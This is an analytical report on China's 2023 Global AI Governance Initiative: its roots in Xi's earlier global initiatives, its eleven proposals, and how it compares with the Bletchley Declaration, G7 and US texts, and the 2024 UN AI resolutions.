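# China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative: Origins, Text and Results

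## Xi's global initiatives and China's AI diplomacy before October 2023

The Global AI Governance Initiative (the Initiative) is a short, non-binding statement on how countries should govern artificial intelligence. Chinese President Xi Jinping announced it in Beijing on 18 October 2023, in his speech opening the third Belt and Road Forum, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). In it, China asks governments to respect one another's sovereignty, supports United Nations talks on an international AI institution, and calls for help for developing countries.

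Most of these positions predated the Initiative. Xi had spent ten years building foreign-policy programmes that used the same terms, and Chinese diplomats had applied those terms to AI since 2021.

### The Belt and Road and the three global initiatives

The Belt and Road Initiative is China's programme of infrastructure, trade and technology projects abroad. Xi proposed it in two parts in 2013, an overland "Silk Road Economic Belt" in September and a "21st Century Maritime Silk Road" in October. *The Belt and Road Initiative* (Xinhua, 2023), a government white paper, gives the official history and names the programme's ultimate goal as a "community with a shared future for mankind". This is Xi's phrase for the international order that China says it wants, one of lasting peace and common prosperity among states with different political systems.

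By July 2023, more than three-quarters of the world's countries had signed Belt and Road agreements, according to another Chinese government white paper ("The World and Japan" Database, 2023). The projects include a railway from China to Laos and a high-speed line between Jakarta and Bandung in Indonesia. Critics have accused China of managing projects carelessly and leading poor countries into a "debt trap". Naoko Eto, a political scientist, reports in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *How AI fits into China's raft of global initiatives* that by 2023 Beijing was promoting smaller projects to counter that impression. The programme's motto, "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", also appears in China's papers on AI.

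Between 2021 and 2023 Xi added three broader statements of policy. He presented the Global Development Initiative to the UN General Assembly by video link on 21 September 2021 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021). China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, then circulated a concept paper. Zhang (2021), in *Letter dated 22 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*, called development the "master key to all problems" and a prerequisite for protecting human rights. If human rights depend on development, a government that raises incomes is already advancing human rights, and a foreign sanction that slows its growth looks like an attack on them. The 2021 paper does not use the words "right to development", but Chinese officials went on to claim such a right in their digital diplomacy of 2023. The paper mentions AI once, alongside big data and 5G, among the technologies on which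 countries should cooperate.

This initiative has some funding. In its September 2023 white paper, the government cites a $4 billion fund for development and cooperation among developing countries, and more than 200 projects that it says have had good results.

The Global Security Initiative followed on 21 April 2022, in a video speech to the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference on the Chinese island of Hainan. It consists of six commitments, which appear in full in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Xi Jinping Delivers a Keynote Speech at the Opening Ceremony* (2022). States should:

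- hold to "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security";
- respect sovereignty and stay out of each other's internal affairs;
- keep to the UN Charter and reject rival blocs;
- take every country's legitimate security concerns seriously;
- settle disputes by dialogue, without "wanton" unilateral sanctions;
- deal with newer dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological risks, as well as military ones.

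The four adjectives in the opening commitment date from 2014, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs defines each of them in *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023). Security is common when every country's safety counts, comprehensive when it covers old and new threats, cooperative when states reach it by negotiation, and sustainable when development removes the causes of conflict. The "common" standard rules out alliances that make their members safer by making outsiders less safe, which is China's standing complaint about American alliances. In *Deep Comprehension of the Global Security Initiative*, translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, Chinese researchers at a leading state-controlled institute openly tie the policy to China's own national security.

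The concept paper of February 2023 devotes two sentences to AI, the fifteenth of its twenty areas for cooperation, listed between biosecurity and outer space. China offers to discuss AI security with other countries, and it wants an international mechanism "with broad participation" and rules based on wide agreement. China does not specify what the mechanism would do or who would run it.

Xi announced the Global Civilization Initiative on 15 March 2023, this time as head of the Communist Party as well as president. He was addressing a video meeting of more than 500 leaders of political parties and organisations from over 150 countries, according to *Xi Jinping Attends the CPC in Dialogue with World Political Parties* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023). In *Join Hands on the Path Towards Modernization*, Xi (2023) named peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom as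 values that all peoples share. He then asked countries not to impose "their own values or models on others". Each country would therefore decide what the shared values mean at home. The September white paper states more bluntly that no model of democracy fits everyone, and that democracy "is not Coca-Cola", with one country making the syrup. Applied to AI, this means that each government should write rules to suit its own "national conditions", a phrase that Chinese diplomats use repeatedly.

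### The data initiative of 2020, and two readings of the series

China had tried a global initiative on technology before any of these three. On 8 September 2020 Wang Yi, then foreign minister, proposed the Global Data Security Initiative at a seminar in Beijing. *The Chinese Side Proposes a Global Initiative on Data Security* (2020), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists its eight points. Among other things, states should not steal important data or carry out mass surveillance of other states, companies should not build backdoors into their products, and nobody should take data from another country without that country's permission. *China's 'Global Data Security Initiative'* (2022), from Stanford University's DigiChina research project, explains that many observers saw it as a response to the Clean Network, a programme of the first Trump administration to keep Chinese technology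 out of internet infrastructure.

Two ideas in it matter for AI. One is cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state decides how to govern the internet and digital technology on its territory. The other is a preference for multilateral rule-making, in which governments negotiate with each other. The United States has long favoured the multistakeholder approach, in which companies, engineers and civil society also help make the rules.

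Eto points out that Xi himself announced the Belt and Road Forum's AI statement and the three initiatives of 2021 to 2023 at international meetings, while Wang's data proposal was "little mentioned" afterwards and ranks below them. This is broadly right but slightly overstated. A launch by Xi is better evidence of a policy's rank in Beijing than of its effect abroad, and Xi did promote Wang's proposal. DigiChina found that he did so at three summits in November 2020 alone, stressing security to one audience and the digital economy to another. Russia, Pakistan, Tanzania and others expressed support, and the Arab League signed a joint version in March 2021. Official mentions then became less frequent, but China was still citing the proposal in 2023.

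Eto interprets the initiatives as China's attempt to change the international order by gaining power in one domain after another: the economy with the Global Development Initiative, the military sphere with the Global Security Initiative, and values with the Global Civilization Initiative. On this reading, the Belt and Road Initiative supplies the practical measures, and the AI statement of October 2023 extends the attempt to a fourth domain, science and technology. In the September 2023 white paper, by contrast, China's government calls the Belt and Road Initiative and the Global Security Initiative public goods, meaning things that China provides and everyone may use. It also says that development, security and civilization support one another.

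The two accounts can be reconciled, since a country can gain influence by providing things that others want, but each has a weakness. Eto wrote in December 2023, when she could see the full series, and her scheme is neater than the actual history. AI had already appeared in a line of the 2021 development paper and as an item in the February 2023 security paper. The public goods account relies on Beijing's own figures for projects and supporters, and a government can "express support" without committing to much.

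### The AI papers of 2021 and 2022

China's first position paper on AI in this series, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), dealt with weapons. In the paper, released in December 2021, China asks countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI and never to use it to start a war or pursue hegemony. It says weapons must stay under human control and people must be able to suspend them at any time. China does not call for a ban, and accepts that countries will go on developing advanced weapons for legitimate defence. It also asks rich countries to help poorer ones govern AI, and objects to "overstretching" national security to block technology. The paper describes security with the same four adjectives as the Global Security Initiative, which Xi launched four months later.

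The second paper, the Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (November 2022), is about ethics and is addressed to governments. China asks them to keep worst-case scenarios in mind, set up early warning of risks, and make developers avoid the premature use of technologies with potentially serious consequences. It also says that AI should always remain under human control. Someone worried about AI safety could agree with most of this. In the last part, China calls for an international agreement on AI ethics that respects each country's own practices, and protests against "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' technology.

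### The positions paper of May 2023

China's fullest statement before the Initiative was the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Positions on Global Digital Governance* (2023), which covers digital policy as a whole. China submitted it for the Global Digital Compact, the non-binding agreement on digital cooperation and AI that UN members adopted in September 2024.

China wants the UN to have the "leading role" in making digital rules, with all member states taking part. Companies, technical communities and civil organisations may "play their part commensurate with their roles and responsibilities", but the size of that part is left open. China also asks for joint management of basic internet resources. According to *China's New UN Internet Proposal Could Resonate with Growing Economies* (Sherman and Komaitis, 2023), China, Russia and others proposed in 2012 that the UN take over functions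 of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, but the attempt failed.

China makes a broad claim to cyber sovereignty, under which states have jurisdiction over the digital infrastructure, data and online activity within their borders, and others should respect the path of digital development that each one chooses. China also warns against splitting the internet. Whether these positions contradict each other, as they appear to, depends on what counts as splitting. China's examples are rival technical standards, separate supply chains and blocked sales of equipment. A critic would think first of national controls on what people can read, and Sherman and Komaitis complain that China blames foreign countries, not itself, for dividing the global internet.

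China declares that the "right to development is the primary and basic human right". Elsewhere in the paper it calls access to digital technology an inalienable right "of all States". People can claim a human right against their own government, while a government claims a right of states against other governments. China moves easily between the two but mostly draws conclusions about the second, opposing interference in a country's affairs in the name of online rights, as well as coercive economic measures.

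The paper includes a duty to respect citizens' rights and freedoms online, but China adds that states may "protect, manage and regulate" online information to stop acts that endanger public order or national security. It wants governments to prevent material including terrorist propaganda, racial hatred, violent content and pornography, as well as incitement to subversion or secession and rumours that disturb "the economic and social order". China's own rules for generative AI, issued that July, contain a similar list and a requirement to uphold "core socialist values". A government could use several of these categories to justify silencing peaceful opponents.

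The sixth of the document's seven sections covers AI, and much of it repeats the 2022 ethics paper almost word for word. China wants developers to make their systems transparent and traceable, check for biased data and keep humans in control. It wants governments to test AI products before use, manage them by level of risk, and prepare emergency procedures and compensation. It also calls for an international framework and standards with "broad consensus", an equal right for states to develop and use AI peacefully, and no use of AI to undermine another country's sovereignty. The section does not propose a new institution.

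Sherman and Komaitis, two internet-policy analysts at the Atlantic Council in Washington, place the submission towards the repressive end of the debate on sovereignty and warn that censorship can advance "under the guise of bridging digital divides". They also think it will appeal to many countries of the Global South, and they blame the West for part of that appeal. They argue that Washington has been vague about what an "open" internet means, and that its talk of democracies against autocracies puts off governments whose main worry is getting people connected. Their example is India, a democracy that refused to sign a G20 proposal on free data flows in 2020, partly because of digital divides and partly to set its own policy.

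### July to September 2023

On 18 July 2023 the Security Council held its first formal debate on AI, chaired by Britain. *Maintenance of international peace and security* (UN Security Council, 2023) records the speeches. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, proposed five principles: ethics first, safety and control, fairness to developing countries, openness, and peaceful use. He said humanity must be able to "press the pause button at critical moments". He also accused certain developed countries of forming "exclusive small clubs" to hold back others' technology, and linked AI to Xi's three initiatives by name.

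The American delegate, speaking next, said that no UN member should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people", and stressed working with companies and civil society. Secretary-General António Guterres had already welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one possible model. Zhang backed a "central coordinating role" for the UN and said that many of Guterres's proposals deserved study, but did not endorse a new body. At least one developing country, Brazil, argued that the subject was better suited to the General Assembly, where every state has a seat, than to the Security Council.

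On 23 August, Xi raised AI with a friendlier audience at the Johannesburg summit of BRICS, then a group of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. In *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China* (Xi, 2023), he said that the members had agreed to launch an AI study group soon, within an existing BRICS institute on future networks. He proposed that they exchange more information and technology and develop governance frameworks and standards together. He also called development "an inalienable right of all countries, not a privilege reserved for a few".

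Three weeks later, on 13 September, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a long plan for reforming global governance, the *Proposal of the People's Republic of China on the Reform and Development* (2023). This was five weeks before the Belt and Road Forum. The plan lists AI as a "new frontier", along with the deep sea, the polar regions, outer space and cyberspace. China asks for the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI, and for developing countries to have a greater voice.

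## What the October 2023 Initiative says

### The announcement

In a long speech, *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development*, Xi (2023) listed eight steps that China would take to support the Belt and Road. The fifth, on science and technology, included two sentences on AI. Xi said only that China would put the Initiative forward at the forum and wanted more exchanges with other countries on AI. He gave no figures for these plans, though he did for several other promises, such as 350 billion yuan of financing from each of two state banks and 100 joint laboratories within five years.

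In a statement the same day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the Initiative as part of China's effort to advance the Global Development, Security and Civilization Initiatives, and said it covered AI development, security and governance.

A day earlier, the United States had tightened its limits on exports of AI chips to China. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explains the changes in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The original controls, of October 2022, took account of how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. The new rules dropped that test and restricted any chip above a certain level of performance or "performance density". They also required a licence to sell these chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. International Business Times reported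 that the chips affected included Nvidia's A800 and H800. The bureau argued that advanced AI could speed up military planning and decisions, and that governments could use it for abusive surveillance.

Britain's AI Safety Summit was also two weeks away, timing that Sihao Huang calls "striking" in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, an analysis for the newsletter ChinaTalk. The summit may well have influenced the date. The chip rules of 17 October are a less likely cause, because China had already made almost all the same complaints about technology restrictions in May.

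On 23 October China's UN ambassador sent the text to the Secretary-General and asked for it to be circulated under five agenda items, including sustainable development, information security, cybercrime and the treaty banning biological weapons (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). A week later the UN distributed it as General Assembly document A/78/565. Circulation puts a text on record at the UN, but governments do not vote on it or sign it.

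### Sovereignty

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) has three introductory paragraphs and eleven proposals. The second proposal is that anyone who provides AI products or services to another country should respect its sovereignty and "strictly abide" by its laws. An American company offering a chatbot in China would have to follow Chinese rules on what the chatbot may say, and a Chinese company selling face recognition in Brazil would have to follow Brazilian privacy law. China also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order".

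The Chinese version, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, differs slightly from the English. It requires providers to accept the legal jurisdiction of the country they sell to, a phrase missing from the English. It also objects to using an "advantage" in AI technology to manipulate others, so the complaint is about countries that are ahead, whereas the English omits "advantage" and could apply to anyone.

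Huang points out that the Initiative has a separate proposal on sovereignty, whereas in July Zhang had spoken only of rules suited to each country's conditions. Huang expects sovereignty to become a core principle of China's AI diplomacy. In its 2021 paper on military AI, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had already opposed using a lead in AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty.

### Equal rights, open source and chips

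The Initiative says every country should have the same right to build and use AI, whatever its size, power or "social system". It calls for countries to share AI knowledge and to release AI technology "under open-source terms", which let other people use and modify it. It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back another country's AI, and disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". "Unilateral coercive measures" is China's usual term for sanctions and export controls that a country imposes on its own authority.

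The Initiative does not name the United States. Zhang (2023), in *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, had come closer to doing so in July, accusing "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs was still making this kind of complaint in a July 2026 paper on cyberspace, protesting that countries were deliberately cutting supply chains.

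The dispute over chips arises mainly because the same chip can train a medical model or a military one. The United States restricts sales because of the military use, and China claims an equal right to the technology. The Initiative proposes nothing to help settle this, such as inspections to show that chips sold for civilian work are still used for it. The Chinese text also opposes only "malicious" obstruction and "malicious" cuts to the supply chain, while the English version omits that qualifier. Under the Chinese wording, a government could defend its own export controls as well meant.

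The open-source appeal is also weaker in Chinese, where the verb is "encourage" rather than "call for". Neither version makes an exception for models that could help someone build a weapon. China was more careful in its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, which it included in a submission to a UN commission (China, 2025). There it asked for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources" and for safety guidelines for open-source communities.

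### Testing, ethics and military use

The fifth proposal is the closest to what Western governments call AI safety. It calls for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and for "tiered and category-based management", in which regulators sort AI products by type and potential harm and apply stricter rules to the more dangerous ones. Regulators should also practise "agile governance", adjusting quickly as the technology changes. Developers should make AI more explainable and predictable, ensure that it "always remains under human control", and build it so that others can review, monitor and trace it. The Initiative does not specify who would run the tests, which systems count as high-risk, or what should happen to systems that fail.

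This approach resembles China's domestic policy. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, issued three months earlier, call for "graded management by category" and equal emphasis on development and security, and the Initiative repeats both ideas.

The proposals on privacy, fairness and ethics resemble those in most countries' AI principles. China opposes the theft, leaking and "other illegal collection" of personal information. It asks developers to avoid bias based on ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender, and wants ethical reviews and clear lines of responsibility. Because the privacy clause refers to "illegal" collection, it does not obviously cover mass surveillance that a government authorises by law. Huang notes that in 2021 China had signed a UNESCO declaration calling for an end to mass surveillance, a pledge at odds with its own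 practice.

China asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI. The phrase comes from the 2021 paper, but the Initiative omits that paper's points about absolute military advantage and suspending weapons. China also asks countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals, a danger that Zhang had raised in July.

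### Developing countries and the UN

The final proposal promises developing countries more "representation and voice" in governing AI. It also calls for assistance to close the gap in AI and in the capacity to govern it, but does not specify a donor or an amount.

The Initiative ends with China's support for "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". This commits China to talks about an institution but leaves the institution's powers and membership open. Huang thinks choosing the UN helps Beijing win favour with developing countries while resisting American restrictions, because those countries have far more influence there than in the G7 or the OECD, whose members are mostly rich. Huang adds that the appeal to fairness is powerful whatever the motive, and that democracies have their own obligation to give developing countries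 a say.

China also welcomes companies and civil society as partners in governing AI and wants "multiple stakeholders" involved, a warmer stance than in its May paper. But it wants decisions made by consensus, "with full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". If consensus means that everyone must agree, any government could block a rule it disliked.

### Where the wording came from

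Much of the Initiative repeats earlier statements, and the Chinese version introduces its appeal for cooperation with the word "reiterate". The table compares five of its passages with the ministry's digital governance paper of May 2023 and Global Security Initiative paper of February 2023.

| Subject | Earlier wording | The Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive groups | May: no "setting up exclusive groups to maliciously obstruct other countries' technological development" | no "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" |
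| Managing risk | May: "agile governance and tiered and categorized management" | "agile governance" and "tiered and category-based management" |
| Human control | May: states should require developers to keep AI "under the control of humans" | developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" |
| Equality | February: "equality in terms of rights, rules and opportunities" | "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" |
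| International body | February: "an international mechanism with broad participation" | UN discussions on "an international institution to govern AI" |

Neither the call for open-source AI nor the proposal for a UN institution appeared in the AI section of the May paper. However, China had praised open digital products elsewhere in that paper, and Zhang told the Security Council that open source had been a principle of China's national AI plan since 2017. The proposal for a UN institution is more definite than the "mechanism" of February, which had no stated link to the UN.

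The Initiative omits some of the safety language that China had used earlier. China's military, ethics and May papers had warned against the "premature use" of technologies that could have serious consequences. The Chinese text of the May paper, *中国关于全球数字治理有关问题的立场*, warns more concretely against using immature technology. The Initiative contains no such warning. It also omits early warning systems, emergency procedures, compensation and the "stop button" that Zhang had wanted in July. In May, China had asked states to require developers to keep AI under control, but the Initiative addresses developers directly and does not ask governments to impose this requirement.

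China did not explain the cuts. Lack of space is an unlikely reason, since the Initiative is about twice as long as the AI section of the May paper. China may have thought it wiser to say less about dangerous technology to an audience of developing countries that wanted more of it, but this is a guess.

### "Safety" or "security"

The Chinese word *ānquán* (安全) can mean either safety or security, so an English translator has to choose between them. Safety usually means protection from accidents and malfunctions, and security means protection from deliberate threats such as hackers, spies or hostile states. The May paper and the Initiative both say that AI should be *ānquán*, but China's English text translates the word as "safe" in the May paper ("safe, reliable and controllable") and as "secure" in the Initiative ("secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable").

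Huang noticed the change and suggested that China could be moving away from the language of safety and ethics towards "more pragmatic policy concerns". Later documents count against this. The Shanghai Declaration of July 2024 and the 2025 action plan, both of which China included in its UN submission, return to "safety" in English, while the Chinese still has *ānquán*. The military paper of 2021 had already used "security", so the wording has gone back and forth, which looks more like translators' habits than a change of policy. China did not abandon ethics either, since one of the eleven proposals begins "We should put ethics first".

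The breadth of the Chinese word *ānquán* probably matters more than its translation. In an interview reproduced in lcbackerblog's *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案* (2024), Lang Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, regards preventing risk as the Initiative's main purpose and gives fake news, privacy and intellectual property as examples of AI's *ānquán* problems. A Western specialist might hear "AI safety" and think first of a system that escapes human control, so two governments could agree on "safe AI" with quite different dangers in mind.

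### What is missing

Nearly every proposal in the Initiative uses the word "should". The Initiative sets no deadlines, commits no money, and creates no body to check whether China or anyone else follows its recommendations. It does not mention frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and it neither defines catastrophic risk nor gives an example of it. The closest it comes is the phrase "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges".

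In an article on the same blog, Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, counts the brevity as a strength and praises the Initiative for covering almost every area of AI governance in simple language. That is a fair defence of a statement of principles, which countries often start with, but a government could endorse all eleven proposals without changing anything it does.

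In early November 2023, an official of China's internet regulator suggested using the Initiative domestically as a guide for developing technical standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

### Censorship and blocked websites

Critics of China's digital diplomacy suspect that sovereignty is a cover for censorship. The Initiative does not mention censorship, and its sovereignty clause protects democracies' laws as much as China's. But a foreign company that must "strictly abide" by local law must also censor where that law requires it. No clause protects citizens' speech from their own government. The Initiative refers to "the rights and interests of humanity" but never to "human rights", which China had used as a heading in May.

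China answers, as it did in its May paper, that each state may regulate online content to protect its citizens. Lang also treats domestic AI policy as a matter of sovereignty, but wants countries to arrive at a common standard. China's argument is partly reasonable, since every government bans some content, but it doesn't address the critics' main point, which is about peaceful dissent. In the Initiative, China asks other countries and their companies to respect its censorship, which predates the document.

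China also urged the world to share open-source AI while its own developers could not easily reach a major library of it. Two days after Xi's speech, the American company Hugging Face, whose website then hosted more than 365,000 open-source AI models, confirmed that people in China had trouble reaching it. Matsakis (2023), in *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms 'regrettable accessibility issues' in China*, reports that China had blocked the site and quotes the company as blaming "government regulations". ChinaTalk's *Hugging Face Blocked! "Self-Castrating" China's ML Development + Jordan at APEC* dates a first interruption to May and the start of a longer one to 12 September at the latest.

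China could reply that openness has always been subject to national law. Article 20 of its generative AI rules lets regulators take "technical measures" against foreign services that break Chinese law, and the accounting firm PwC interprets this as a legal basis for blocking them. It is unclear whether regulators relied on that article against Hugging Face. The reply is consistent with the sovereignty clause, but it makes the open-source clause a much weaker commitment, because China objects when other states keep technology from Chinese developers while reserving the right to do so itself.

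### Room for cooperation

Huang nevertheless thought that other governments could work with parts of the Initiative. Its call for testing by level of risk was close to what the United States, Britain and the EU were proposing, and none of them would object to human control or to keeping AI away from terrorists. Huang recommended that democracies hold talks with China on specific shared dangers, including those from frontier models, much as rival powers negotiate over nuclear weapons and climate change. Such talks would not require democracies to compromise on ethics.

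This argument is persuasive but incomplete. Officials can compare testing methods without first agreeing on censorship or chips, and an offer to discuss risk levels is easier to accept than a slogan about a shared future. But the Initiative does not mention frontier models, the subject on which Huang most wanted cooperation. China accepted language on them two weeks later, when it joined the Bletchley Declaration.

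## Bletchley, US-led declarations and the Global Digital Compact, 2023 to 2024

### China at Bletchley Park

On 1 November 2023, China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed a statement on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, is mainly about frontier models. The governments warned that these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not. They were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI that does not do what people want. The Initiative, issued two weeks earlier, contained no warning this specific.

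China probably agreed because the declaration required little of it. Governments promised to keep talking, support research and develop policies on risk, but each could choose its own policies. The declaration twice gives "national circumstances" as a reason for countries to differ, a phrase close to China's own "national conditions". It also supports AI capacity building (the training, equipment and finance that help a country to use and govern AI itself). It does not mention chips, censorship or democracy. It does mention human rights, but China regularly accepts that in international texts. China's main concession was on where talks would continue, since the governments chose "existing international fora" and future AI safety summits, with no special role for the UN.

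China also gained a platform for its Initiative. Ten days later, its ambassador in London presented the Initiative's eleven proposals to British readers in a Times article, *We will work with global community on AI* (Zheng, 2023). Zheng mentioned the summit but not the declaration or frontier models. He repeated the Initiative's complaint about "exclusive groups" but left out those about sanctions and supply chains. China seems to have seen the declaration and the Initiative as compatible, but to have been much keener to promote the Initiative.

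Some British politicians had not wanted China there. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, asked Rishi Sunak to withdraw the invitation, but Sunak argued that a serious AI strategy had to involve all the leading AI powers. China was one of them, with 40% of the world's large language models against 50% for the United States, according to an estimate by the brokerage CLSA. Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023), from a Chinese state newspaper, cites reports that Britain considered keeping Chinese delegates out of half the sessions for fear of spying. On the opening day the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, said on television that it "might not be appropriate" for China to join sessions among "like-minded countries". A Chinese security expert told the newspaper that this was the American habit of forming a "small circle" against China.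 China joined the statement of principles but not the more practical agreement on the second day, in which a smaller group of governments and leading companies agreed to test new models.

China's delegate, Vice Minister of Science and Technology Wu Zhaohui, spoke at the opening session. He asked for developing countries to have more say in governing AI and for help closing the gaps in technology and in the capacity to govern it. He offered to work on AI safety with everyone and called for an international mechanism with "universal participation". He also promoted the Global Development, Security and Civilization Initiatives. Most of this repeated the Global AI Governance Initiative, but Wu had a point about representation, because only three African countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) were present.

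China and the United States did not always join the same statements at later summits. The United States joined the ministerial statement at Seoul in May 2024, but China did not. In February 2025, China signed the Paris summit statement, which the United States refused to sign. Both endorsed the New Delhi summit declaration in February 2026.

### Four texts compared

Two American-backed texts appeared at almost the same time as the Bletchley Declaration. One was the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States had first launched in The Hague in February 2023. The other was the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, issued by the G7, a group of seven rich democracies.

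| | The Initiative | Bletchley Declaration | US-led military declaration | G7 Hiroshima code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | China alone | 28 countries and the EU | 47 states in November 2023, later 58 | G7 countries and the EU |
| Scope | All AI, with one sentence on military use | All AI, but mainly frontier models | Military AI | The most advanced AI systems |
| Main risk named | "Unpredictable risks"; misuse by terrorists; interference in other states | "Catastrophic" harm from frontier models | Accidents, bias and unintended behaviour | Help with weapons and cyberattacks; self-copying models; threats to democratic values |
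| Sovereignty | Suppliers should respect it and obey local law | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Human rights | No mention, only "the rights and interests of humanity" | Governments should protect them | No mention, only the laws of war | Companies should respect them and states must |
| Access to technology | Equal rights, open source, no "unilateral coercive measures" | Support for capacity building | No mention | Digital literacy, but also protection of intellectual property |
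| Venue | The UN | Existing forums and later summits | Talks among endorsing states | The G7, with the OECD and others |
| Legal force | None | None | None, but states pledge to carry it out | None; voluntary for companies |

The participation figures for the US-led military declaration count endorsements, while those for China's Initiative count workshop attendance. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* reports that Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsing states on the day the Bletchley summit opened. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* reports that the total soon rose to 47. It later reached 58, but China was not among them. The endorsing states promised to apply ten measures and to make their commitment public. The Initiative has no list of supporters. About 40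 countries have taken part in workshops on it, but China has not published a full list of them, and a country can attend without endorsing anything.

On weapons, the American text is much more useful than the Initiative. It covers legal reviews, training, testing, supervision by senior officials, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In 2021, China had made a similar point about suspending weapons, but it left this out of the Initiative.

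The G7 code is the most detailed of the four texts on frontier models. Its eleven actions for developers include outside testing before release, public reports on what a model can do, and protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). China could have accepted much of this, but it would have had more trouble with the rule that companies should not build AI that undermines "democratic values", and possibly with the protection of weights, since it had just asked the world to share AI under open-source terms. The Bletchley Declaration was the only one of the four that both Beijing and Washington supported, and it contains neither China's clauses on sovereignty and sanctions nor the G7's on democracy.

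### Two resolutions at the UN

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions on civilian AI, one led by the United States and one by China. The American resolution, 78/265, is titled *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*. It had 55 sponsors, not including China, when the United States tabled it on 11 March.

American diplomats had been trying to win China's support for the resolution since December, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). They took comments from about 120 countries. Developing countries secured language on threats to jobs and on the electricity and broadband that people need to use AI. China joined "at the last minute", according to Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024). The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 21 March, according to the United Nations'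 *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. By then it had 123 co-sponsors.

China was already preparing a resolution of its own, on capacity building. *At UN, China seeks greater state control over internet* (Lynch, 2024), a report for the development news site Devex, describes a draft from May. Several passages closely followed the Initiative, including the clause on respecting other states' sovereignty. American and European diplomats called the draft "unbalanced", mainly because it did not mention human rights. The United States also refused to accept any language questioning its right to impose sanctions.

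The final text of the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), number 78/311, differs a lot from the May draft.

| Subject | China's draft, May 2024 | Final resolution, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Companies should respect "the sovereignty of other States" | No mention |
| Sanctions | "Deep concern" about "unilateral coercive measures" | Concern about "actions inconsistent with international law" |
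| Human rights | No mention | Countries must respect them |
| Open-source AI | Countries should "scale up" its use | Countries should "consider the benefits and risks" of doing so |
| Role of the UN | "Central role" in shaping cooperation on AI capacity building | "Important role" in AI capacity building; "central and coordinating role" in development cooperation |

China gave up most of what was distinctive in its proposal and got a resolution that the United States could support. The UN General Assembly's draft of 25 June still listed only 28 sponsors, including Cuba, Iran and Venezuela but not the United States. Only four countries (Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia) were early sponsors of both the US and Chinese resolutions. When the Assembly adopted the Chinese text by consensus on 1 July, it had more than 140 sponsors, including the United States. China also backed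 the US resolution, though not at the start.

The wording on sanctions was vague enough that Washington could say its export controls were consistent with international law and China could say they were not. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, used another clause, which calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that Fu thanked the United States for its "positive role", then argued that a proposed American rule to restrict investment in Chinese AI was at odds with such an environment.

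The two resolutions still differ in emphasis. In the American one, *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024), the Assembly asked countries to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law, and affirmed that people have the same rights online as offline. The resolution also covers testing, labels for AI-generated content, privacy and copyright at length, and supports "trusted cross-border data flows". The Chinese resolution has no equivalent passage on data flows or on giving up AI systems that violate rights. It borrows most of the American definition of trustworthy AI, including respect for human rights, but leaves out "privacy preserving".

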